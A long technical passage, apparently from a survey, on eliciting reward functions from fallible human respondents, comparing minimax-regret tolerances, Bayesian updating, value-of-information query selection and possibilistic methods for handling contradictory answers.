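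### The regret that remains

Suppose the respondent answers every query as if B were worth 0.5. With a tolerance of ε, B's true value could be anything from 0.5 − ε to 0.5 + ε. A policy that gives B a share x has a regret of 10xε at the lower end and 10(1−x)ε at the upper end. Taking A and B equally often minimizes the maximum regret, which is then 5ε, or 0.25 for ε = 0.05 and 0.75 for ε = 0.15.

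The respondent would give the same answers whether B was worth 0.5 − ε or 0.5 + ε, so no number of bound queries, at any threshold, can separate the two cases. The floor comes from allowing any answer within the tolerance. Repeated answers could reveal more if the errors were independent and random.

The floor on minimax regret falls quickly as the value the respondent has in mind moves away from 0.5. If d is the distance between them, repeated queries bring minimax regret down to 5(ε² − d²)/ε when d is less than ε, and to zero when d is at least ε. For a respondent who correctly thinks B is worth 0.6, d is 0.1. Minimax regret then cannot fall below 0.42 if ε = 0.15, but it can reach zero if ε = 0.1, which lets the system settle the decision.

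More actions make the floor higher. Suppose that a single state has n actions, and that all of them appear equally good to within ε. The minimax-regret policy takes each equally often, but the opponent can make one action worth ε more than it appears and all the others worth ε less. Max regret is then

(1 − 1/n) · 2ε/(1−γ)

With five actions and γ = 0.9, this is 16ε, or 0.8 for ε = 0.05. As n grows, it approaches the earlier bound of 2ε/(1−γ).

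Ajtai and colleagues prove a similar limit for comparisons between items. If three items have values within the tolerance of one another, or nearly so, the respondent may claim that the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Given these answers, whichever item a deterministic method picks could be worse than the best by twice the tolerance, so no such method can guarantee a smaller error. A planner can do better by mixing actions, but the formula shows that this advantage shrinks as the number of actions grows.

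The floor also affects when the system should stop. If ε is 0.15, a respondent's target of at most 0.5 max regret may be unreachable, and a loop that stops only at that target would then never end. The system should therefore also stop when the intervals that matter are all close to 2ε long, and report the remaining regret.

The decision can also be settled while the rewards are still uncertain. When B is worth 0.95, two answers are enough, although B's interval is still [0.525, 1]. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a small regret bound for one set of options does not show that the respondent's values have been learned accurately, and that the bound generally does not carry over to another set. If the device later gained a third action worth 0.8, the system would have to ask more about B. B's existing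 interval would remain valid if ε was large enough.

### What "not sure" adds

If "I'm not sure" means the reward is within ε of the threshold, then with wider constraints it has the same effect as answering both "yes" and "no". For ε = 0.125 and a threshold of 0.5, "yes" gives [0.375, 1] and "no" gives [0, 0.625], while "not sure" gives their overlap, [0.375, 0.625]. Vayanos and colleagues use the same kind of constraint when someone is indifferent between two options. They prove that a system planning for the least helpful answers can ignore this reply when choosing questions, because "not sure" always narrows the set at least as much as a definite answer.

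Definite answers can also become more informative. If the respondent says "not sure" whenever the reward is within the tolerance of the queried bound, a "yes" at 0.45 means the reward is above 0.45 + 0.125 = 0.575, and B is certainly better than A.

But with this inference, overestimating ε can exclude the true value, whereas with the wider constraints it only makes the bounds looser than necessary. Suppose B is worth 0.6 and the respondent is unsure only within 0.05 of a threshold, but the system assumes 0.125. The respondent gives a definite "yes" at 0.52, and the system wrongly concludes that B is worth more than 0.645. Reading a definite "yes" as r ≥ b − ε is safer, even when the respondent can answer "not sure".

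A "not sure" from a carer who doesn't understand the question can also exclude the true reward. The system could ask why the carer is unsure, or leave the interval unchanged and waste only one query.

### Choosing the tolerance

With wider constraints, we need to know how wrong an answer can be rather than whether it is right. The table shows the effect of different values of ε after a wrong "no" at 0.5, when B is worth 0.6.

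| ε | Interval for B | Share of B | Reported max regret | True regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | [0, 0.5] | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | [0, 0.55] | 9% | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | [0, 0.6] | 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.15 | [0, 0.65] | 23% | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | [0, 0.75] | 33% | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | [0, 1] | 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The guarantee fails below ε = 0.1, the actual size of the error. At 0.05 the reported max regret is about half the true regret. At 0.5 the guarantee holds, but the answer changes neither the policy nor its max regret.

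If ε is too small, the system gets no sign of the problem. Even with wider constraints, each midpoint lies between the highest threshold with a "yes" and the lowest with a "no", as long as the interval is longer than 2ε. After the wrong "no" at 0.5, the system therefore never asks above 0.5 again, so it never receives a contradictory answer. If the true value of B is 0.95 and ε is 0.15, the interval approaches [0.35, 0.65]. The system then reports a max regret of 0.75, while the true regret is 2.25.

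The average unsure ranges from the lottery experiments suggest a starting value for the tolerance ε, but a guarantee has to cover a respondent's worst error. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the rough estimate from the standard gambles in Lebanon, an ε of 0.15 covers only 68% of them, and covering 95% requires 0.29. Single answers from a respondent this imprecise cannot give both a reliable guarantee and a low max regret. The tolerance can differ between rewards, since a carer may judge prompts much more precisely than emergencies. The bound is then the sum, over all state-action pairs, of |g(s,a) − f(s,a)| times the tolerance for that pair.

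Vayanos and colleagues suggest setting their total budget to Γ = 2σ√K · erf⁻¹(2p − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of random influences on the value of each option, K is the number of queries, p is the desired probability that the budget is large enough, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function. For p = 0.95, the budget is 7.4σ for ten queries and 23σ for a hundred.

The rule adds up the random influences as if errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but a mistake about one query does not make up for a mistake about another. Each answer needs slack only if it is wrong, so the average slack per answer is at most 0.24σ, for a total of at most 2.4σ for ten queries and 24σ for a hundred. The budget is generous for the short questionnaires that Vayanos and colleagues have in mind, but it could be too small for a planner that asks hundreds of questions.

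Their experiments give some idea of how much a wrong choice matters in practice. They used data on 22,165 homeless adults to build 25 candidate housing policies, each with 17 attributes, and simulated the decision-maker. After seven queries, their method consistently recommended the best policy if the answers contained no errors. With errors of σ = 0.025, it recommended a policy ranked sixth or better. They then chose Γ using the wrong σ. When the system adapted each question to earlier answers, the worst-case true regret changed by 0.01 on average, on a normalised scale. When it fixed all the questions in advance, the change was 0.03, and the recommended policy's worst-case rank changed by 2.44 places.

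These results are reassuring about the quality of the recommendations but less so about the guarantee, because averages over many settings can hide cases where the budget was too small and the true regret exceeded the reported regret.

### Sensitivity analysis

The system can compute max regret for a range of ε values rather than just one, using only the answers it already has. This may be close to the "regret-based sensitivity analysis" that *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* left for future work.

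After the "no" at 0.5, the minimax regret in the example is 5ε/(0.5 + ε). If the respondent accepts a max regret of 0.5, this is low enough as long as ε is at most 0.056. The evidence from lotteries suggests that the respondent could be wrong by more than that, so the system should not stop there, even though max regret is 0 under the hard constraints. If the respondent had said "no" at 0.3 instead, always taking A would have had no regret for any ε up to 0.2, and stopping would have been much easier to defend.

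For a fixed policy f, the calculation is simple even in larger problems. By the formula for the advantage of one policy over another, a competing policy g gains ε times the sum of |g(s,a) − f(s,a)| over the pairs whose bounds come from answers. Each competitor's advantage is a straight line in ε until a bound reaches the end of the original scale, and f's max regret at each ε is given by the highest line. The competitors with the steepest lines would benefit most from errors, so the answers most worth rechecking are those for the pairs where these competitors differ from f.

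*Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) analyzes a total error budget in this way. Its simulated decision-maker compares sure outcomes with lotteries, and the system sets each lottery's probability at the midpoint of the remaining interval, much as in a series of bound queries. As the budget Γ rises from 0 to 1, the worst-case value of the best decision falls. A respondent can use the curve of this value against Γ to decide how much guaranteed value to give up for protection against larger mistakes, but it does not show how large the mistakes are.

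## Bayesian updating and the value of a noisy answer

Wider bounds keep the true reward in the feasible set only if the respondent never errs by more than ε, and one slip can exceed any useful ε. A Bayesian system avoids the problem by excluding nothing. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rewards, and each answer makes some of them more likely and others less. (The calculations for the two-action example, and other derivations that name no source, follow from Bayes' rule and do not come from the literature.)

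### Updating on an answer that may be wrong

If P(r) is the prior density of a reward, Bayes' rule gives the posterior density after an answer:

P(r | answer) = Pr(answer | r) · P(r) / Pr(answer)

The response model gives Pr(answer | r), and Pr(answer) is its average over the prior. With constant error rates, a "yes" at b multiplies the density by 1 − p_fn where r ≥ b and by p_fp where r < b. A "no" multiplies it by p_fn where r ≥ b and by 1 − p_fp where r < b. The system then normalizes the density.

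Boutilier prints the "yes" update with 1 − p_fn below the threshold and p_fp above it, which would make a "yes" evidence for a low reward. Under his own response model, the two factors should be swapped. The printed formula is correct for the question "Is the value below b?", which is how he words his sample queries, so the error probably comes from switching between this wording and its opposite.

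In the two-action example, suppose every reward for B between 0 and 1 is initially equally likely, and p is 0.1. After a "no" at 0.5, the density is 1.8 below 0.5 and 0.2 above it. B's reward is below 0.5 with probability 0.9, and its mean is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.3. A subsequent "yes" to the same question would undo the update. If the respondent has answered this question "no" m more times than "yes", the odds that B's reward is below 0.5 are 9^m to 1.

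Bayesian updating can account for mistaken answers only if the response model allows for them. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) starts from a prior but treats each answer to a standard gamble as a constraint, so the density drops to zero on the side of the threshold that the answer rules out. It does so even though it describes answers as most error-prone right around the point of indifference.

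### The best policy for an uncertain reward

Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, its expected value depends only on the mean of each reward:

E[Σ f(s,a) · r(s,a)] = Σ f(s,a) · E[r(s,a)]

For a risk-neutral planner, one that maximizes average value, the policy with the highest expected value is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. Perrault and Boutilier (2019) state this in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* and point out that it holds even if the rewards are correlated. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) chooses its final policy this way.

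The system therefore needs only an ordinary planning algorithm, without the mixed-integer program or the nondominated policies of the minimax-regret method. It also never needs to choose between actions at random. However, averaging over reward functions assumes that a unit of reward means the same in all of them. Boutilier warns that this assumption needs justification, and suggests that readers uneasy with it think of the numbers as money.

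After the "no" at 0.5, B has a mean of 0.3, so the system always takes A. Hard constraints lead to the same policy, but with a max regret of 0. The Bayesian system still gives B a 10% chance of being better than A, by 0.25 on average, so its expected loss is 10 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.25. It can also recover if the "no" was a mistake, since two later "yes" answers at 0.5 would raise the mean of B to 0.7 and the system would switch to B.

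### What an answer is worth

A query's expected value of information is the expected value of the best policy after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected value of the best policy now. The calculation for the first query in the example, at 0.5, is as follows.

| Answer | Probability | Mean of B | Best policy | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" | 50% | 0.7 | Always B | 7 |
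| "No" | 50% | 0.3 | Always A | 5 |

With the answer, the expected value averages 6. Without it, both policies have an expected value of 5, so the query is worth 1.0. With a perfect respondent, B would have a mean of 0.75 after a "yes", and the query would be worth 1.25.

In general, a flip probability p removes at least a fraction 2p of a query's value. A respondent who errs with probability p gives the same mixture of answers as one who answers correctly with probability 1 − 2p and otherwise tosses a coin. The coin tosses carry no information, and the system cannot tell them apart from the other answers. The loss can be much greater if one policy is ahead at the start. If A were worth 0.7, a query at 0.7 would be worth 0.45 with a perfect respondent but only 0.16 with p = 0.1, because an unreliable "yes" puts the other policy only slightly ahead of A.

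With the logistic model and κ = 10, the query at 0.5 is worth 1.09. This is more than with a constant p of 0.1, because most mistakes occur close to the threshold, where they cause little loss.

The same calculation selects the threshold. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, for independent utilities and error-free answers, the most valuable threshold is always a point where two strategies tie. If A were worth 0.7, the system would first ask about B at 0.7 rather than at the midpoint.

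### When no single answer is worth having

After a "no" at 0.5, asking the same question again has a one-step value of zero. The respondent will say "no" again with probability 0.82, and the system will keep taking A. With probability 0.18 the respondent will say "yes", which returns the system to its prior, where A and B are equally good. Neither answer raises the expected value above 5. Asking at a different threshold doesn't help either, because a "yes" at any other threshold leaves the mean of B below 0.5.

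Two answers together do have value. The respondent says "yes" twice in a row with probability 0.09, and the expected value then rises from 5 to 7. A plan to ask again, and to ask a third time only after a "yes", is therefore worth 0.18. It takes 1.18 queries on average, so it is worthwhile if each query lowers the total value by less than about 0.15. A system that looks only one step ahead would stop after the first answer even if each query lowered the value by almost nothing.

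*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) selects questions one step at a time because this is simpler than planning a whole sequence, and it also suggests using the one-step value to decide when to end elicitation. The example shows why stopping on that value is risky. Chajewska and colleagues instead stop when the expected loss falls below a chosen level. If that level were 0.1, the system would continue at the example's expected loss of 0.25, but it could not use the one-step values to choose a question because they are all zero.

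The system never gets stuck if it chooses the query that most reduces uncertainty, measured as entropy, as in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017). After the "no", it would ask about the median of B, 0.28, and gain 0.53 bits. A query at 0.5 would yield only 0.21 bits, although 0.5 is the threshold for choosing between A and B. The drawback is that the system uses queries on details that matter less for the policy.

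Noise can also ruin greedy rules that work well without it. Golovin et al. (2010) show this in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* for generalized binary search, which is related to the midpoint rule and is near-optimal when the observations are correct. They propose another greedy rule, EC2, and prove that it is competitive with the best possible sequence of queries.

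### Elicitation as a sequence of decisions

Boutilier's own solution is to plan the whole sequence. He treats elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the system cannot see the state and has to infer it from observations. The hidden state is the respondent's utility function, which never changes. The system can ask a query, at a cost, or make a final decision, which ends the process. The value of having beliefs P is

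V(P) = max{ max_d EU(d, P), max_{i,b} [ −c_i + ρ Σ_answer Pr(answer | P) · V(P_answer) ] }

EU(d, P) is the expected utility of decision d, c_i is the cost of asking about outcome i, and ρ is a discount factor for the questioning itself. P_answer stands for the beliefs after the answer. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, the value of a query includes the value of the queries that may follow it.

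Boutilier demonstrates the advantage with seven outcomes. The first six form a circle, and the respondent likes two neighbouring ones (worth 0.9 to 1) and dislikes the other four (0 to 0.1). Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the favourite. Six decisions each give an equal chance of either outcome in one pair, and a seventh guarantees the remaining outcome, a safe one worth 0.7 to 0.8.

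The safe decision has an expected utility of 0.75. If the respondent correctly confirms liking one outcome, two pairs remain possible, and the best risky decision has an expected utility of 0.725. Under a one-step rule, the system therefore asks nothing and takes the safe decision. But two or three correct answers identify the favourite pair, which raises the expected utility by 0.20 to 0.95. With Boutilier's query cost of 0.02, the queries reduce that gain by about 0.05 on average, if we ignore discounting and his 3% error rate. His system reached the right decision after two queries in one sample run and after three in another.

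The equation has no convenient exact solution because the utilities and thresholds are continuous. Boutilier represents the beliefs as a mixture of weighted boxes, each with uniform density. A query cuts a box in two, and the answer changes the weights according to the error rates. For example, after the "no" at 0.5, the beliefs about B consist of [0, 0.5] with weight 0.9 and [0.5, 1] with weight 0.1. The number of boxes can double with every answer, so the system discards boxes with very low weights or fits a smaller mixture.

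The system approximates the value of asking each type of query with a quadratic function of the box's bounds and the threshold. It trains these functions before questioning the respondent, by repeatedly applying the equation for V to random boxes. The totals in this table are the number of these updates multiplied by Boutilier's average times.

| Outcomes | Decisions | Full updates | Seconds per update | Total time |
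| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 160,000 | 0.074 | 3.3 hours |
| 7 | 7 | 160,000 | 0.173 | 7.7 hours |
| 20 | 30 | 240,000 | 0.57 | 38 hours |

Choosing a query during the conversation took several hundredths of a second on a computer from 2002. Boutilier also tried a bidding problem with four goods and three possible bids for each, which gives 81 decisions and 16 outcomes.

He measures success mainly by the Bellman error, which is how far the approximate values are from satisfying the Bellman equation. The error was about 2.5% with both four and seven outcomes. This checks the value function, but he leaves a systematic count of queries to a longer version of the paper. He reports that the system frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical queries, and attributes this to the rough approximation.

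Another possible cause is how Boutilier values a query for a mixture of boxes, which is by taking the weighted average of the query's values for the separate boxes. Boutilier gives a proof that this average equals the value for the mixture, but the proof assumes that V is linear in the beliefs. V is a maximum, so the average can be too high. After the "no" at 0.5, A is best in the first box, with a value of 5, and B is best in the second, with a value of 7.5. The weighted average is 5.25 before costs, but asking once more and then deciding is worth only 5. The formula values every query as if the answer would reveal which box contains the truth, so it encourages too many queries. A low Bellman error would not rule out this problem if the error was calculated with the same formula.

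### Choosing between options instead of judging a number

Later work found a less computationally intensive way to select good one-step queries of a different kind, called choice queries, in which the respondent picks the best of k options. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, show that the best choice query is also the best shortlist, the set from which the respondent's pick has the highest expected utility. In the two-action example, asking the respondent to choose between A and B for one step is equivalent to a bound query at 0.5, because A's value is known to be 0.5.

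For any choice query, the options that the system would recommend after each possible answer form a shortlist. A respondent who picks the best option from this shortlist does at least as well as the system would by recommending one after the answer. The best shortlist is therefore at least as valuable as the best query. It cannot be more valuable, because the system can always recommend the option that the respondent picks.

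*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) extends the proof to noisy answers. With a constant error rate, the result still holds for sets of at most k options. With logistic errors, the best shortlist is nearly optimal as a query, and for two options the shortfall in expected utility is at most 0.28/κ. This limit comes from pairs whose utilities differ by 1.28/κ, because larger differences are easier to notice and mistakes over smaller ones lose less utility.

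How useful this guarantee is depends on the noise. In an example with five options, they calculate the value of information for all ten pairs:

| Response model | Value of the best pair | Guaranteed shortfall at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 0.124 | 0 |
| Constant error rate of 0.1 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Logistic, κ = 10 | 0.112 | 0.028 |
| Logistic, κ = 1 | 0.020 | 0.28 |

With κ = 1, the guarantee allows a shortfall fourteen times the value of the best query, so it is useless. Half of the pairs have no one-step value at that noise level.

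Finding the best shortlist is also easier than finding the best query, because the system doesn't have to search for a new recommendation after every possible answer. The shortlist search is still slow when there are many options, so Viappiani and Boutilier suggest building the set one option at a time. If answers contain no errors, a pair built this way is guaranteed at least 75% of the best pair's expected utility. In the five-option example, that is 0.51, less than the 0.55 available without asking anything, so the guarantee alone does not ensure a useful query. In *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020) handle noisy comparisons when there are too many options to list, and choose each query with a mixed-integer program.

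*Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* shows that no query with k possible answers has a higher one-step value than the best query about which of k decisions is best. This suggests asking the carer to choose between two complete policies for the hand-washing device. But the carer would have to predict how each policy plays out over many steps, and might err more often than on a question about a single prompt.

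### The price of a prior and a posterior

A Bayesian system needs a prior, and a bad one can prevent the system from asking the questions that would correct it. Suppose the prior gives B only a 5% chance of being above 0.5, spread evenly over that half, while B is really worth 0.6. The system would switch to B after two "yes" answers at 0.5 but not after one, so under the one-step rule it asks nothing and always takes A, for a true regret of 1. A prior that gave no probability to rewards above 0.5 would be worse, because no number of answers could change the policy.

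Chajewska and colleagues reply that the prior can be learned from data instead of guessed. Medical centres collect utility functions from many patients, and a system can use these to learn how values vary among similar people. The makers of the hand-washing device could do the same with data from earlier carers. But the answers in such a database also contain errors. Random errors make the prior too wide, which mostly leads to extra queries, but a shared bias, such as the higher values that titration produces, would shift the prior for every new respondent.

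Computation is less of an obstacle for bound queries than the doubling number of boxes in Boutilier's mixture suggests. Each answer concerns one reward, so rewards that are independent in the prior stay independent, and the system can store a separate distribution for each. If it asks five queries about each of the hand-washing device's 12 numbers, each distribution needs at most six levels, for a total of at most 72, while the equivalent mixture could contain about 2.2 billion boxes.

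Choosing a query is harder than updating on its answer. Computing a query's exact one-step value requires solving a planning problem for each possible answer. With two possible answers and one threshold for each of the 900 state-action pairs in the computing-centre problem, this requires solving 1,800 planning problems before every query. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses a score that takes less computation, the reduction in reward uncertainty weighted by an estimate of how often the optimal policy will reach each pair. The posterior also becomes difficult to compute when the reward model is more complex or the feedback comes in several forms. *MAVRL* (2026) calls that problem "doubly intractable" and uses an approximate posterior.

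Perrault and Boutilier use shortcuts to make estimating a query's value feasible in a problem with 3.5 million states. Their system controls a simulated home's heating and cooling, and asks the user how much money would make up for a change in temperature. The simulated user's answers are noisier when the question concerns conditions unlike those of the recent past. Each hour, the system considers one candidate query, estimates its value from ten sampled answers, and asks it only if that value exceeds the query's cost. These steps take about two seconds.

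Over 1,000 hours, the system made about 180 queries and earned $892 on average after query costs. A version that asked every hour earned $664, since it paid $348 for its queries instead of $58. A version that asked for the first 200 hours and then stopped earned almost as much in total as the system, $861, but did worse when later rewards were discounted (55.0 compared with the system's 64.6). Most of the gain in total reward therefore came from asking less, and the choice of when to ask mattered more for the discounted reward.

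### An average guarantee

If the respondent's reward function is a random draw from the prior and the response model is right, no other way of choosing a policy from the same answers does better on average. The loss for a particular respondent can still be much larger than the system expects. If B is worth 0.95 and the respondent mistakenly says "no" at 0.5, the system reports an expected loss of 0.25 but loses 4.5. Max regret doesn't help either, because when p is above zero, no answer ever excludes a reward. The max regret of always taking A therefore stays at 5 after any number of answers.

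A Bayesian would reply that when people often answer wrongly, there is no useful worst-case limit without further assumptions, such as the cap on wrong answers in some robust methods. The Bayesian would add that the posterior describes the risk more fully than a single number. After the "no", there is a 10% chance that always taking A has any regret, and a 2% chance that the regret exceeds 4. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions policies that are robust to the remaining uncertainty as one use of a posterior over rewards. But a planner that gives extra weight to bad outcomes is not risk-neutral, so it cannot rely on the posterior mean alone.

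### A wrong response model

Mistakes in the response model are more dangerous, because more answers can make them worse. For example, the respondent may consistently believe that B is worth 0.45. If the system assumes independent errors with p = 0.1, three "no" answers at 0.5 reduce its estimated chance that B is above 0.5 to 1 in 730. The system then reports an expected loss of about 0.003, while the true regret is 1.

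Overestimating the respondent's precision has a milder effect. Suppose the system assumes that each answer is wrong with probability p = 0.1, and repeats the query at 0.5 until one answer leads the other by two. If the assumption is right, the system ends on the wrong side 1.2% of the time. But a logistic respondent with κ = 10, for whom B is worth 0.6, answers wrongly 27% of the time, and the system then ends on the wrong side 12% of the time.

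The natural Bayesian remedy is to treat the response model as uncertain too. Suppose the system assigns a 10% probability to the respondent basing every answer on a fixed idea of B that is unrelated to the truth and equally likely to be above or below 0.5. Otherwise, the errors are independent with p = 0.1, as before. After three "no" answers, the probability that B is above 0.5 is 6.7% instead of 0.14%, and the expected loss is 0.17. After ten, the probability has risen to 12%, because a respondent with independent errors would probably have said "yes" at least once by then. A long run of identical answers now makes the system less confident, but only because somebody included this kind of bias in the model and chose a probability for it.

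## Keeping worst-case guarantees when answers contradict each other

If a respondent says that B is worth less than 0.5 and later that it is worth at least 0.55, treating both answers as hard constraints leaves no feasible reward function, so max regret is undefined. A Bayesian system can still use contradictory answers, but it needs a prior and controls regret only on average. Possibilistic elicitation and mistake counting need no prior and still choose by regret. Possibilistic elicitation weights each answer by a confidence level, while mistake counting keeps every candidate reward function that contradicts few enough answers.

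Researchers designed both methods for choosing from a list of options by means of pairwise comparisons. The versions for reward intervals and planning below are original constructions, as are the calculations for action B. They use these four answers from a respondent for whom B is worth 0.6:

| Is B worth at least ... | Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | yes | 0.9 | yes |
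| 0.5 | no | 0.6 | no |
| 0.55 | yes | 0.7 | yes |
| 0.8 | no | 0.9 | yes |

The standard loop would never ask about 0.55 after the "no" at 0.5, so both methods need some queries outside the current interval.

### Nested sets from confidence levels

Adam and Destercke (2021), in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, start from possibility theory, which gives every candidate a possibility between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1, so many candidates can be fully possible at once. For bound queries, the method works like this:

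1. The respondent gives an answer with a confidence level c, or the analyst sets one level for all answers. Rewards that agree with the answer keep a possibility of 1, and the others get 1 − c. A confidence of 1 gives a hard constraint, and a confidence of 0 has no effect.
2. The system combines the answers by giving each reward the lowest possibility that any answer assigns to it.
3. For each possibility level, the system collects all rewards that reach it. Lower levels give larger sets, and each set contains the ones above it.
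4. The system computes a policy's max regret in every set and averages the results, weighting each set by the gap between its level and the next one down. It then picks the policy with the lowest average.

Step 2 makes the sets easy to find, because each one is simply the ordinary feasible set for the answers above some confidence level. The four answers about B give:

| Possibility level | Answers used | Interval for B | Weight |
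| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | all four | empty | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | confidence above 0.6 | [0.55, 0.8] | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | confidence above 0.7 | [0.3, 0.8] | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | none | [0, 1] | 0.1 |

The best policy takes B 60% of the time, with an averaged max regret of 0.66 and a true regret of 0.4. The innermost set is empty, which shows that the answers contradict each other. The degree of inconsistency, which measures how severe the contradiction is, equals 1 minus the highest possibility of any reward. Here it is 0.6.

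Adam and Destercke count the regret in an empty set as zero so that elicitation converges, but this can lower the regret even when the system has learned nothing about the reward. Suppose the respondent says "no" and then "yes" to the same question at 0.5, both with confidence 0.7. The two answers cancel out, so the system knows no more about B than it did at the start, when minimax regret was 2.5. But every reward now has a possibility of 0.3, so the averaged regret is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. Dividing the averaged regret by the highest possibility would restore the 2.5, and would raise the 0.66 above to 1.65. Adam and Destercke criticise Bayesian methods for rescaling in this way because it hides the conflict, but a system could report the degree of inconsistency alongside the rescaled regret.

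In a planning problem, each set is a box, so the existing algorithms still work. The master problem has a separate δ for each set and minimises their weighted sum, and the subproblem runs once per set. If the carer of the forgetful person chooses from five confidence levels, there are at most six sets. But a single contradiction about one prompt would empty the inner sets for every reward, so it seems better to build and rescale the nested intervals separately for each reward before combining them into boxes.

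### What the averaged regret guarantees

Adam and Destercke prove that a policy's averaged max regret is never below its max regret under hard constraints from the same answers. So if every answer is correct, the policy's true regret cannot exceed its averaged max regret. They add that this bound is no longer guaranteed once some answers are wrong. They therefore overstate the result in their abstract, where they claim the guarantees of the hard-constraint approach without its strong assumptions.

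The reported regret limit can also be wrong when no answers contradict each other. After a single wrong "no" at 0.5 with confidence 0.7, the system always takes A and reports a limit of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The true regret is 1 if B is worth 0.6, which is within the limit, but 4.5 if B is worth 0.95, and the system can't tell from the answer that the limit has been exceeded.

A weaker guarantee tolerates mistakes. When the answers do not conflict, Adam and Destercke interpret the averaged regret as an upper limit on expected regret, with the confidence levels as lower limits on probabilities. If a "no" with confidence 0.7 is right at least 70% of the time, always taking A loses at most 1.5 on average, whatever the prior. The requirement is much stricter with several answers. If all have confidence 0.7, the chance that they are all right must be at least 70%, so ten independent answers would each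 have to be right about 96.5% of the time.

### How well the possibilistic method works

Adam and Destercke tested the method on 200 simulated choices among 30 options with four criteria. The simulated user answered correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise, so about 15% of the answers were wrong. They stopped asking questions at the first contradiction, after 15 questions, or when the averaged regret reached zero. For this test they combined answers by multiplying the possibilities instead of taking the lowest.

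| Assumed confidence | Average true regret | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032–0.055 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030–0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063–0.100 |
| 1 (hard constraints) | 0.105 | 0.082–0.127 |

Lower confidence cut the loss by more than half. Some of that reduction may come from stopping early, since no contradiction arises under the strict method and it keeps collecting wrong answers. The first contradictions appeared as early as the third question.

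The method does not seem to need an accurate confidence level, as 0.5 worked as well as 0.7. *Uncertainty in preference modelling* (Destercke, 2026) likewise reports that underconfidence slows convergence only slightly and that moderate overconfidence does limited damage. Hard constraints are the extreme case of overconfidence, and in Destercke's simulations the true regret they led to grew with the mistakes.

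### Repairing the answers

After finding a contradiction, the system could try to remove the wrong answers and continue. *Identifying and repairing inconsistencies in preference elicitation* (Adam and Destercke, 2022) uses maximal coherent subsets, which are groups of compatible answers that become contradictory if any other answer is added. The four answers about B have two such subsets. One drops the "yes" at 0.55 and leaves [0.3, 0.5], where A is best. The other drops the "no" at 0.5 and leaves [0.55, 0.8], where B is best.

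Listing these subsets is NP-hard in general but easy for intervals, and Adam and Destercke extend the easy case to boxes, so bound queries suit this method. It can still be unclear which subset to trust. In one of their examples, three right and three wrong answers produce four overlapping subsets of similar size, and nothing about the subsets shows which answers are wrong.

Adam and Destercke (2023), in *Handling Inconsistent Preferences using Possibilities and Information Fusion*, compare several repairs by the difference in score between the user's favourite option and the recommended one:

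| Method | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Hard constraints | 0.125 |
| Possibilistic, without repair | 0.0373 |
| Naive correction | 0.233 |
| Assume a fixed number of correct answers | 0.130 |
| Keep the most certain coherent subset | 0.0459 |
| Keep the best coherent subset | 0.00695 |

The abstract does not describe the experiment or define the naive correction. Destercke's later talk repeats the four repair results and attributes them to 100 simulations with batches of 20 answers. It leaves out the first two rows, which may therefore come from a different experiment.

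If the rows are comparable, naive correction is worse than no correction, and no practical repair beats the possibilistic method used alone. The best subset does far better, but Destercke calls it an "unreachable gold standard". In the PhD thesis "Learning Preferences under Severe Uncertainty", Loïc Adam (2024) makes the more modest claim that repair provides information about which answers are wrong, or at least how many.

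Repair also brings back false certainty. For B, the most certain subset keeps the "yes" at 0.55 because its confidence of 0.7 is higher than the 0.6 of the wrong "no". The system then always takes B, which is correct. If the respondent had been more confident in the wrong answer, the system would always take A and report a regret of 0, just as if it had not detected the contradiction. It would be safer to use the repaired answers to choose the next question but keep computing regret from all the original answers.

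Gaudillier, Belahcène and colleagues (2025), in *Théorie des possibilités et modèles numériques linéaires pour l'inférence*, study a simpler repair, which discards every answer whose confidence is at or below the degree of inconsistency. They show that computing this degree takes polynomial time when the answers are linear constraints. For B, the degree is 0.6, so the repair discards only the wrong "no". However, it can also discard hesitant answers that have nothing to do with the conflict, which is known as the drowning effect. For example, a contradiction about prompts could remove a carer's uncertain but accurate answers about delays. With bound queries, the system can avoid most of this loss by computing the degree separately for each reward, since answers about different rewards never conflict when the rewards are independent.

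With additive rewards, however, the answers can conflict even if all of them are right, because a sum of separate components cannot express interactions between them. For example, a carer may mind a prompt more when the person is about to finish the step anyway. In the 2023 simulations, the system assumed too simple a model of the user's preferences and found a contradiction in 8% of cases after five answers, 30% after ten and 40% after 15. In the remaining cases, according to Adam and Destercke, the user's preferences did not really involve the interactions the model left out.

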